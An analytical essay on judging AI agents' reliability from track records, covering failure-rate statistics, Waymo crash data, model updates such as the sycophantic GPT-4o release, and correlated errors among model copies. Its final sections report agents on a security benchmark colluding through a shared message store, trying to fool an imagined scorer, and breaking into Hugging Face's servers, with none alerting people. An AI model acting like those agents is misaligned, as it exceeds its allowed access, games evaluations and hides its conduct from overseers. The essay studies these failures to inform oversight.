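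*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such models use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters for cars much safer than people. For a car with an 80 per cent lower death rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula for a statistically significant difference gives 78 million miles, less than the 275 million they require of a car that never kills anyone. An exact calculation gives a test of about 580 million miles with no more than two deaths, which a car that safe would have a better than four-in-five chance of passing. So only cars slightly safer than people need many billions of miles.

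Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had reached 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (CleanTechnica, 2025), and the company reports 271.3 million by June 2026. Its fleet of about 4,000 cars now adds roughly 50 million miles a quarter, more than twice what Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would drive in a year.

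Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95 per cent less frequent, which implies three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With three crashes, the upper limit on the rate is about 7.75 divided by the distance, which is less than a seventh of the human rate. The difference is far too large for chance to explain, but it depends on how Waymo calculated the human rate from police reports and mileage estimates for each city.

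An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, supports the direction of the result. It covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers', according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that the present system of data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other critics in the article say that the comparison sets new cars with expensive sensors against an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, and so may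 mostly measure the value of automatic braking.

Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so even with no deaths, Waymo would have fallen just short of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no worse. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a 2026 article on the news site tucson.com, reports one death in federal data for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was hit by another car. Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but its other comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. If this death is counted the same way, the distance required rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and any death outside those twelve months would raise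 it further.

Waymo gathered this evidence by carrying passengers in a few cities and then in more. Before its first driverless trip, it had to base its confidence on other evidence, as a developer does when it releases an agent.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same program can be far more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into a rate for another. Waymo's miles come from cities where it hardly snows, as Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out, so they are weak evidence about Minneapolis in January. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites there. Its comparison with human drivers covers city streets and leaves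 that situation out.

An AI agent may behave differently in trials than in use because it detects that it is being tested. In war, trials will also differ from use because an enemy does not choose situations at random. An enemy who finds the one input in 10,000 that makes an agent fail can use it every time, so a low average failure rate gives an army little protection against deliberate attack.

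Repeating scenarios makes trials less independent. Suppose a tester writes 300 scenarios and runs each 100 times without a failure. If the agent tends to do the same thing whenever it meets the same scenario, the 30,000 runs provide little more evidence than 300 independent runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 per cent instead of 1 in 10,000. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that this happens, since they were all-or-nothing on most medium-length tasks. Testers therefore learn more from a new scenario than from another run of an old one, although new scenarios take more work. In use, copies of one model may also fail together, and an average failure rate does not measure that risk.

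### An officer's few grave decisions

Officers make thousands of ordinary decisions, and a long record is good evidence about those. Decisions that could destroy a battalion are much rarer, and some officers retire without facing one. If an officer has faced twenty and handled them all well, the exact formula puts the upper limit on the officer's failure rate at 14 per cent. Even at one such decision a month, an officer would need 2,500 years to face 30,000 of them.

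By this arithmetic, an agent that has passed 1,000 simulated versions of the same decision has a much better record, with an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on its failure rate. Most commanders would still choose the officer, and they could be right, because the rule of three doesn't account for what the tester knew before the trials began.

Bayesian inference is a way to include that knowledge. It starts with a prior, a numerical belief held before seeing the evidence, and updates it as results come in. A simple prior for a failure rate is a set of imaginary trials, with *a* failures in *m* attempts. After *n* real trials with *f* failures, the expected failure rate is (*a* + *f*)/(*m* + *n*).

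An observer who considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely in effect starts with one imaginary failure in two attempts. After the officer's twenty good decisions, the observer expects a failure rate of 1/22, or 4.5 per cent. Suppose instead that an army has watched thousands of similar officers fail about once in 1,000 such decisions, and so starts with one failure in 1,000. After the same twenty decisions it expects a failure rate of 1/1,020, or about 0.1 per cent. Nearly all of its confidence comes from the other officers. The uninformed observer would reach the same 0.1 per cent for the agent after its 1,000 simulated trials. That estimate depends on the simulations resembling real use, just as the army's depends on this officer resembling the others.

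### Where a prior about people comes from

Part of the army's prior is common knowledge about people. They share fears, habits and a need for sleep, and most are strongly reluctant to kill those on their own side. The army can therefore rule out many failures without any trials. Superiors can also notice trouble early, since a tired officer usually becomes slow and careless before collapsing.

Selection strengthens the prior. Imagine that one candidate in ten is reckless, and that each of three boards removes half the reckless candidates and 5 per cent of the others. Among those who pass all three, about 1.6 per cent are reckless. This assumes that the boards make mistakes independently. Boards that read the same reports make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be higher.

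An officer's past decisions help predict future ones only because character is stable. Armies can rely on that stability less when conditions change, as Gonen's superiors found in 1973. Both the prior and trials are then poorer guides, because the cases behind them came from different circumstances.

### Why the same prior may not fit a model

Past experience supports a prior only if the new case belongs to the same population as the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini raise this problem for software, where nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two products are. They also observe that software fails from unobvious combinations of events rather than degrading gradually under stress, so good performance in a hard case does not guarantee good performance in an easier one. Claude Mythos Preview's mixed results on long and short tasks showed that AI models can be like this too.

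Models learn from human writing and may have absorbed much of how people reason, so a prior about people may partly apply to them. This is plausible for common situations, which the writing covers well, but less convincing for rare ones. A model that writes like a person may also lead its users to assume a resemblance that nobody has tested.

Developers could instead build a prior from their earlier models. If an observer started with no other knowledge and a developer's last ten models had all met some standard, the next model's chance of meeting it would be 11/12, or 92 per cent. This follows from Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an unbroken run of n successes, (n + 1)/(n + 2). That chance is too low for anything critical, and the new model may differ from the others in ways that matter.

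Strong claims about a developer's methods can't fill the gap unless evidence supports them. Littlewood and Strigini describe an observer who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has an even chance of running a million more. In one version of their example, the observer must have put that chance at 46 per cent before the test, so the test added almost nothing. A researcher who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem in this way with colleagues reaches a similar conclusion about cars in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers. The researcher notes that developers don't start from ignorance, because they take many precautions, but that confidence after safe driving still depends heavily on confidence before it.

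Designers can instead combine safeguards so that they don't need such confidence in any one component. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British guidance for nuclear plants, under which engineers should never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and they connect it with adding separate safety mechanisms. The same approach would suit an AI agent. If the agent attempts a forbidden action once in 10,000 tasks, and a separate check misses one attempt in 100, a forbidden action succeeds about once in a million tasks. Showing that rate directly would take three million clean trials, but testing the parts separately takes about 30,000 for the agent and 300 for the check. The two rates can be multiplied only if the check does not fail in the same cases as the agent, which is easier to believe of a simple block on permissions than of a second copy of the model.

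## What is left of a track record when the model is replaced?

A track record applies only to the version of the model that produced it. An organisation that replaces the model inside an agent keeps its own tests, its experience of the developer and its notes on the old version's failures. These help it assess the new model faster than it assessed the first, but they do not guarantee that the new model will behave the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT within days, although the update had done well in testing and kept the existing version's name.

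### What a new version changes, and how often

More than the weights can change. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) also lists the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider adds to every conversation), the method for turning the model's probabilities into words, the documents it can retrieve, the filters, the caching of earlier results and the routing of requests. A provider can alter any of these without retraining the model. As early as 2023, researchers found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

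A new model takes the lead every few weeks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place on Epoch AI's capabilities index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, while GPT-4 had led for about a year. Customers need not switch each time, but developers also withdraw old versions. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT on 5 March 2026. It later announced in its *Release Notes* (2026) that from 31 August people signed in with a ChatGPT account could no longer use GPT-5.4 in Codex, and told them to move their custom agents and scheduled tasks to a named replacement.

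Suppose a unit had given such an agent 100 tasks a day for the 179 days before its withdrawal, and it had never failed. By the rule of three, those 17,900 tasks would put the upper limit on the agent's failure rate at about 1 in 6,000 by the day it was withdrawn, when the unit's evidence about it would have been strongest.

Developers using OpenAI's programming interface can choose a dated version of a model, which stays fixed for longer. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* sets 23 October 2026 as the end date for a GPT-4 version from June 2023, so a customer could have relied on it for more than three years. A research model dated 26 June 2025 lasted less than 13 months. ChatGPT users have less control. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant Update* (2026). OpenAI also changes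 models without renaming them. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) describes an update meant to make the model's answers more natural and easier to read.

### A new commander and a new model

When a battalion gets a new commander, the soldiers lose an officer they know, but the successor arrives with a file of reports by several raters. That record follows the officer from post to post. People tend to attach an AI model's record to its name, but the developer can put a different system behind that name. The new system has test scores but no service record of its own.

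Everyone in a battalion can also see that the commander has changed, and can watch the new one more closely for a while. An agent with a new model may have the same tools, instructions and role, so its users may keep delegating as before.

The successor may also follow the same instructions differently. In a thread on OpenAI's forum about the retirement of two older models, one developer wrote that the specialised Codex models did exactly what a specification said, whereas GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were "trying to be smart", added things and took shortcuts. The developer acknowledged that this might suit people who start without a specification. This is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, the newer models are like a subordinate who takes more latitude from the same order, and a commander would want to know that before issuing another.

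### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and over the following year released five major updates focused on the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such an update. OpenAI takes a model already trained on text, trains it further on examples of good answers, and then uses reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers on things such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

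The April update included changes to make better use of feedback, memory and fresh data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them).

Before release, OpenAI ran automatic tests, safety tests, trials by its own expert staff and a comparison in which a small number of users tried the new model. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and its published principles discouraged it, but none of the tests the company used to decide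 on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the test results were favourable, despite the experts' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

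More testers might not have helped, because user ratings were part of both the training and the test. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to a model that agrees with them, training on their ratings makes the model agree more, and it then scores higher on the test. Evaluation reports have the same weakness when every rater likes officers who brief well. A few days of ordinary use revealed what the tests had missed, and OpenAI could restore a version whose behaviour it knew.

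OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when it could not measure them perfectly. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned trials with volunteers for some releases and said it would give its experts' impressions more weight. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

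Some users valued the version they knew. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back because some paying customers said they needed more time to move their work (OpenAI, 2026). It retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026.

### "Proven in use"

Safety engineers have argued for decades about how far a good record covers a changed system. An operator who claims that equipment is "proven in use" offers its past service as evidence that it is safe. Salako, Strigini and Zhao explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (2021) that the international standard IEC 61508 accepts such evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Under this rule, an AI agent's record would stop counting as evidence each time the agent was updated.

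Identical use is also a demanding condition. Zhao cites tests in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 per cent on another. A user with nine-tenths of their questions of the first kind would get correct answers about 87 per cent of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 59 per cent. Neither could rely on the other's experience, even though both used the same model.

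Salako and colleagues think it is fair to object that the standard is too strict, because a small change rarely makes a system much less reliable. The old evidence still has some value, though it is hard to work out how much. The objection is persuasive for an ordinary program, where an engineer can often point to the lines that changed, but less so for a neural network. Further training can adjust weights that the model uses for many tasks, and a developer can misjudge how much an update changes, as OpenAI did when it thought its April update was subtle.

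An assessor can sometimes argue that the change was an improvement because the developer used better methods or removed known faults. Salako and colleagues accept both as evidence but describe how each can mislead. A better process occasionally produces a bad product, and the old system may have been an unusually good product of a worse process. Repairs sometimes introduce new faults. The number of repairs is also a poor measure of improvement, as Zhao shows with Adams's study of nine large IBM programs. About a third of the faults Adams examined each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these would prevent one failure in 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten.

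The case that a change has made a system safer is strongest when engineers keep the old system and add an independent safety check. If the check works as intended, the new system can fail dangerously only where the old one already did. An agent's operator can therefore keep most of its record after adding a block on certain actions, but not after replacing the model, even if the block stays in place.

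### A replacement that is probably better

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out what an assessor may claim about a new system when the old one has a good record and the new one is probably no worse. Regulators already reason this way. French railway law, for example, requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before.

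Let p be the probability that the old system fails on a task, and c the assessor's confidence that the new system's probability of failure is no higher. If the assessor knows nothing else, the cautious assumption is that the new system always fails if it is worse than the old one. The expected failure rate is then at most cp + (1 − c). For an old system that fails once in 1,000 tasks and a confidence of 90 per cent, this gives 0.0009 + 0.1, or about 10 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the assessor's doubt about the new system, so the old system's good record alone supports almost no claim about its replacement.

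Tests strengthen the claim quickly, because a system that fails often would not pass them. In the next table, the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 tasks.

| Tests the new system passes without a failure | Worst expected failure rate, if 90% sure it is no worse | Worst expected failure rate, if certain it is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.14% |
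| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% |

After 1,000 clean tests, the assessor's doubt about the replacement hardly matters. But the worst-case failure rate never falls below 1 in 1,000, however many tests follow. The assessor hasn't said how much better than that the old system was, so both systems could have exactly that failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues recommend describing the old system's record more fully, which removes or lowers this limit.

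Even then, the old record helps only an assessor who is nearly certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, an assessor who is 90 per cent confident of this needs 100,000 clean tests to support a failure rate of about 1 in 8,800. The usual calculation, which ignores the old system, reaches that rate with 99 per cent confidence after 40,394. If the assessor is certain, 100,000 clean tests support a rate of about 1 in 38,000, for which the usual calculation needs 175,000. The comparison is loose, because their method gives an expected rate and the usual calculation gives a confidence limit.

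Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is too optimistic to treat a new system as if it had the old one's record and then add its test results, even if the assessor is sure the new system is better. Suppose the old system fails either once in 100 tasks or once in 10,000, and both are equally likely. If the assessor assumes the same of the new system, 1,000 tests without a failure practically rule out the worse rate, and the expected failure rate comes to about 1 in 10,000. But the old system may have been the bad one, and the new one may have improved only to 1 in 1,000. It would then pass all 1,000 tests 37 per cent of the time, so testing is less likely to expose it than if it had not improved at all. Allowing for that possibility raises the expected rate to about 1 in 2,800.

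Littlewood and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and knew of nobody who had estimated c in practice. For the repair of a known fault they suggest 0.5, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. For an AI model a single figure would mean little. The GPT-4o update did well on OpenAI's automatic tests but flattered users more than the previous version did, so an assessor who correctly expected no loss of ability could still have been wrong to expect no loss of honesty. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a new component can meet its specification better than the old one and still make the whole system less reliable, if the specification left out something the system needed. The forum user's complaint about Codex would be an example.

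### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. If the maker needs to change the device later, the FDA generally requires a further application. In 2019 the agency proposed an alternative for software that learns, called the predetermined change control plan.

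In its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks a device's maker to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device, and the maker can then make the listed changes without applying again for each one. For example, a firm whose software looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, and specify in advance which images it will test the new version on and what detection rate that version must reach.

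The changes must stay within the device's intended use, and the maker must describe them specifically enough for someone to verify them, according to Healthcare Dive. Other modifications still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). So far, most makers of AI-enabled devices do not use the plans. Researchers who counted the plans called this a "missed opportunity" (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

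Under such a plan, the regulator trusts a method of changing versions rather than a single version. This suits a device with one purpose and a measurable result. The developer of a general model would struggle to write such a plan because it does not know what people will use the next version for. A plan's tests can also miss important problems. The GPT-4o update would probably have satisfied a plan built on the tests OpenAI used in April 2025.

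An organisation that runs its own agent could use the idea more easily. It could decide beforehand that a new system prompt requires one set of tests, a new tool a larger set, and a new model a full reassessment with reduced latitude. The staff who want the upgrade would then not be deciding, on the day it arrives, how much testing it needs.

### Old tests and the developer's reputation

The tests are the easiest thing to carry over, since the new version can take them on the day it arrives. Zhao distinguishes fault-finding tests from acceptance tests. Fault-finding tests concentrate on hard or suspicious cases, as a driving instructor does with difficult manoeuvres. Acceptance tests, like the driving examination, should resemble the use that follows. A collection of the old version's mistakes is a fault-finding test. It can show whether the new version repeats them, but not how often it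 will fail at work. To estimate that, the organisation needs a random sample of its ordinary tasks.

Zhao suggests a rule for an agent that handles billing disputes. The customer accepts a version only if it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2.5 per cent of conversations end in a serious failure. That takes about 120 conversations with no serious failures, or about 190 with one, and a company could repeat the test for every update. A stricter limit would require more conversations each time, because each new version starts again from zero.

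Old tests can also give unfair or outdated results. Zhao cites Sclar and colleagues, who changed only the format of the instructions given to an older Meta model and saw its accuracy vary by up to 76 percentage points. Instructions that an organisation refined for the old version may therefore make the new one look worse than it is. A fixed set of tests does not measure faults that nobody thought of when writing it, as with sycophancy. Test answers can also leak into later models' training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

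A developer's history is a different kind of evidence. Commanders trust an unfamiliar team because they know who trained it. Similarly, a buyer could look at how many of a developer's updates had serious faults, how quickly the developer withdrew them and whether it explained what had gone wrong. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update counts in the company's favour on the last two points.

The weakness is that the developer's methods change along with its models. The April update used a reward signal that OpenAI had just added, so earlier updates came from a slightly different process. Major Greg Search, a US Air Force test pilot who supervised an AI-controlled aircraft in flight tests, writes in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) that a bug in the latest software update would cause errors even in an agent whose training data covered ten thousand flawless years.

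### Keeping the old version

A user who holds a model's weights can refuse an update. The officer who proposed a qualification record for agents, in War on the Rocks, also argues that units should use models whose weights they control, because a commander can then examine the model, train it for a mission and keep using it when the connection to a vendor fails. He adds that a unit can lose a vendor for political reasons, and cites the 2026 order for federal agencies to drop Anthropic's models. When he wrote, he was running Qwen3.6, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on his own computers and had not yet moved to the newer Qwen3.8.

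Fixed weights come closest to meeting the "proven in use" condition, but the rest of the system can still change, and so can the work. Any retraining for a mission also produces a new version. The owner gives up later improvements and keeps the known faults, which an enemy has more time to study. By the officer's own account, the leading models with downloadable weights are Chinese, which many armies would not accept.

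Part of the old version's track record can carry over to the new version if the two run side by side. The old version keeps doing the work, while the new one receives the same tasks and its answers go to a reviewer. Whenever the new version fails, either the old one also failed or the two gave different results, so the new version's failure rate cannot exceed the old version's rate plus the share of tasks on which they differ. If the old version fails once in 1,000 tasks and the two differ on one task in 100, the new one fails on at most 1.1 per cent of tasks. Experts can lower this limit by checking only the tasks on which the two differ and counting those the new version got wrong.

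The method carries over a very good record only if the versions hardly differ or the experts examine a great many differences. The result also depends on who compares the versions. In OpenAI's trial, a small group of users compared the old and new versions and preferred the wrong one. Comparison is harder when an agent works in many steps, because once the two versions choose different actions, the old one's choice determines what happens next and nobody sees where the new one's choice would have led. Organisations can partly solve this by letting the new version act on a few low-risk tasks, with the old one ready to take over.

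All of this has to happen while both versions are available. OpenAI's notice about GPT-5.4 in Codex gave users 31 days. A user running 100 tasks a day could make 3,100 comparisons in that time, and if the versions differed on one task in twenty, experts would have 155 cases to judge before the old version was withdrawn. ChatGPT users had 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. A battalion can ask for a longer handover between commanders, but most customers of an AI company have to accept the date in the notice.

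## Does the record of one copy count for all copies?

The record of one copy counts for other copies of the same model version if they do similar work under similar instructions. But the copies share the version's faults, so a thousand of them working for a day supply far less evidence than a thousand independent trials. They can also go wrong together. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents, nearly all of them copies of one research model, joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, most within a day.

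### What copies can pool

A battalion commander's file describes one person, and a board can't add another officer's successes to it. Copies of a model version have the same weights, so an organisation can put all their results into one record. A thousand copies that each handle 100 tasks a day complete 30,000 tasks in about seven hours. If none fails, the rule of three gives a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. This speed matters because the record stops applying when the developer replaces the version.

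Corrections spread just as fast, because a developer can change every copy at once, as OpenAI did when it restored the earlier GPT-4o to all its users in about a day. An army that corrects one captain's bad habit still has to find and correct it in the others. But someone has to collect the results from the copies and act on them, since one copy doesn't normally learn from another's mistakes.

### Why a thousand copies may be worth ten trials

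Suppose n observations each have variance σ² and any two have correlation r. Their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m independent observations has variance σ²/m. These variances are equal when m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r), so the n correlated observations are as informative as that many independent ones. m never exceeds 1/r, however large n is.

| Copies, one result each | Worth, if r = 0.001 | Worth, if r = 0.01 | Worth, if r = 0.1 |
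|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 |

A correlation of 0.1 can easily arise. Suppose an agent never fails on 99 days in 100, but on the remaining day something in the work, such as a new format for incoming files, makes every copy fail on a tenth of its tasks. The average failure rate is then 1 in 1,000, and two results from the same day have a correlation of about 0.1.

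If 1,000 copies do one task each for 30 days, the user has 30,000 results, and there is a 74 per cent chance that all of them are clean. If they are, the rule of three puts the upper limit at 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. By the formula, each day's results count as only about ten independent ones, so the month's results count as 300. That raises the upper limit to 1 in 100, which is a much weaker claim but is above the true rate.

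A user in this position needs results from more days and more kinds of work, because extra copies add almost no evidence. An officer makes far fewer decisions in sixteen years than an agent makes in a month, but makes them under many more conditions. The correlation between copies matters less if tomorrow's work will be just like today's, because today's results then count almost in full.

Correlation also changes how bad a failure can be. Suppose an army fills 100 posts with officers who each have an independent 5 per cent chance of failing badly in a crisis. About five will fail, and the chance that 20 or more do is less than one in a million. If the army instead fills the posts with copies of one AI model that respond identically to the same crisis, and the model has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the expected number of failures is still five, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all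 100 fail together.

Copies can fail together for reasons outside their weights. The officer who proposed a qualification record for agents also warns in War on the Rocks that the data centres serving commercial models are obvious targets. Losing one could stop every copy it runs.

### Errors that models from different makers share

Research suggests that buying models from several developers helps an organisation avoid these problems less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The study found that models' errors were correlated, and more strongly when the models were accurate, came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. One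 weakness of the measure, acknowledged in the paper, is that some wrong answers are nearly right, and good models may choose them for good reasons.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure, which adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger in models trained further to follow instructions, and switching to a different architecture did not seem to be enough to make the mistakes varied again.

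The closest match to the formula comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and it was 0.78 after the researchers removed questions whose answers might have leaked into training data. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

When their errors correlate at 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more such models could never raise that above 1.3. Three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are worth 2.1, and a large crowd of them approaches five. The comparison is loose because the human figure comes from earlier work by other researchers, and because events that surprise everybody push all forecasters' errors in the same direction. But people face such surprises too, and the gap is wide.

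These results weaken the case for one safeguard designers rely on, a separate check on the agent's actions. In the earlier example, an agent attempted a forbidden action once in 10,000 tasks and the check missed one attempt in 100, so a forbidden action would succeed once in a million tasks. If the check is another language model that shares half of the agent's blind spots, it might miss half the attempts, and a forbidden action would then succeed once in 20,000 tasks.

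Computer scientists studied the general problem before language models were widely used. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that choose job applicants either by their own judgement or with an algorithm they all share. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own judgement, the firms can make worse hires overall when they all use it than when each relies on its own judgement. A firm that chooses second from the same ranking repeats the first firm's mistakes, when its own judgement might have found someone the algorithm underrated.

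Later theoretical work is more reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest loss that shared advice can cause in one type of hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there is not grave. It does not settle the question for other models of monoculture. Armies also face a danger that firms in a hiring market do not, because an enemy may search for a shared algorithm's blind spot in order to exploit it everywhere on the same day.

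### How the conduct spread at OpenAI

In the Hugging Face incident, copies pooled both their work and their faults. The main accounts are METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day with a longer technical report.

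In early July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

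On 8 July an agent that had judged its task impossible left a request for help in a shared software store. Other agents found it and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many messages were too short for an outsider to follow, yet other agents understood them at once. METR suggests that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models.

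The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct code for any task without doing the task. OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not check their method, so they could have submitted the codes. But they had read the benchmark's published description and concluded that a scorer would check their method as well as their answer, so hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool a check that did not exist. The same misreading had spread through the whole group, and having more copies did not correct it.

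Some agents thought Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might hold useful information. At first, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board took part in the effort to get it. On 11 July one agent showed that it could reach data on the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to help. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in. According to OpenAI, they had obtained limited internal data and copied four private code repositories by the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

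Many of the agents had recognised that this was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Another hesitated because the action was unauthorised, but when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it went ahead as if someone with authority had approved. Under mission command, a subordinate may depart from an order to serve the commander's intent, but a message from a fellow subordinate doesn't change that intent.

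A few agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." An agent that worked on the attack vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, calling it manipulation. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person. It found between three and six, and saw none that alerted anyone. Among 700 officers, one would expect at least one to tell a superior.

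Counting the agents one by one would have been badly misleading. OpenAI's timeline shows no intrusion into Hugging Face by these agents before 10 July. A tester who had checked 500 of them on 9 July would have found no intrusions, and the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 0.6 per cent on the rate of such conduct. Two days later, nearly every agent on the board was taking part. The 700 agents that joined are not 700 independent pieces of evidence about the model, because most of them were responding to the same discovery and the same messages.

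OpenAI also missed the main advantage of identical copies, which is that one copy's lapse is a warning about all of them. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and an internal team saw some of this late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders who handled a later outage did not know what the messages meant.

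Once OpenAI understood the problem, it could act on every copy. By 23 July it had shut down the workloads of the whole model family, apart from one little-used version that it found and stopped on 29 July. It also stopped models derived from the one responsible. An army that found misconduct by one officer would have no grounds to suspend everyone who had attended the same academy.

The same ability to share work could be useful. METR thinks the group achieved things that even a long-running single agent probably could not have. Agents near the end of their allotted effort handed their notes to copies that had more left. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment, prompted by the incident, in which agents worked together on a worthwhile problem and succeeded where the authors' earlier tools had not.

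### What the investigators could not settle

The accounts disagree about what motivated the agents. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined at the peak and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60. OpenAI calls the search for solutions a primary driver, though it also describes how beliefs about the scorer kept agents going. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which compares the accounts, adds that Hugging Face's own investigators thought the agents were after the reference solutions. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding solutions better would do little to stop agents that already have the answer and are trying to satisfy an imagined examiner.

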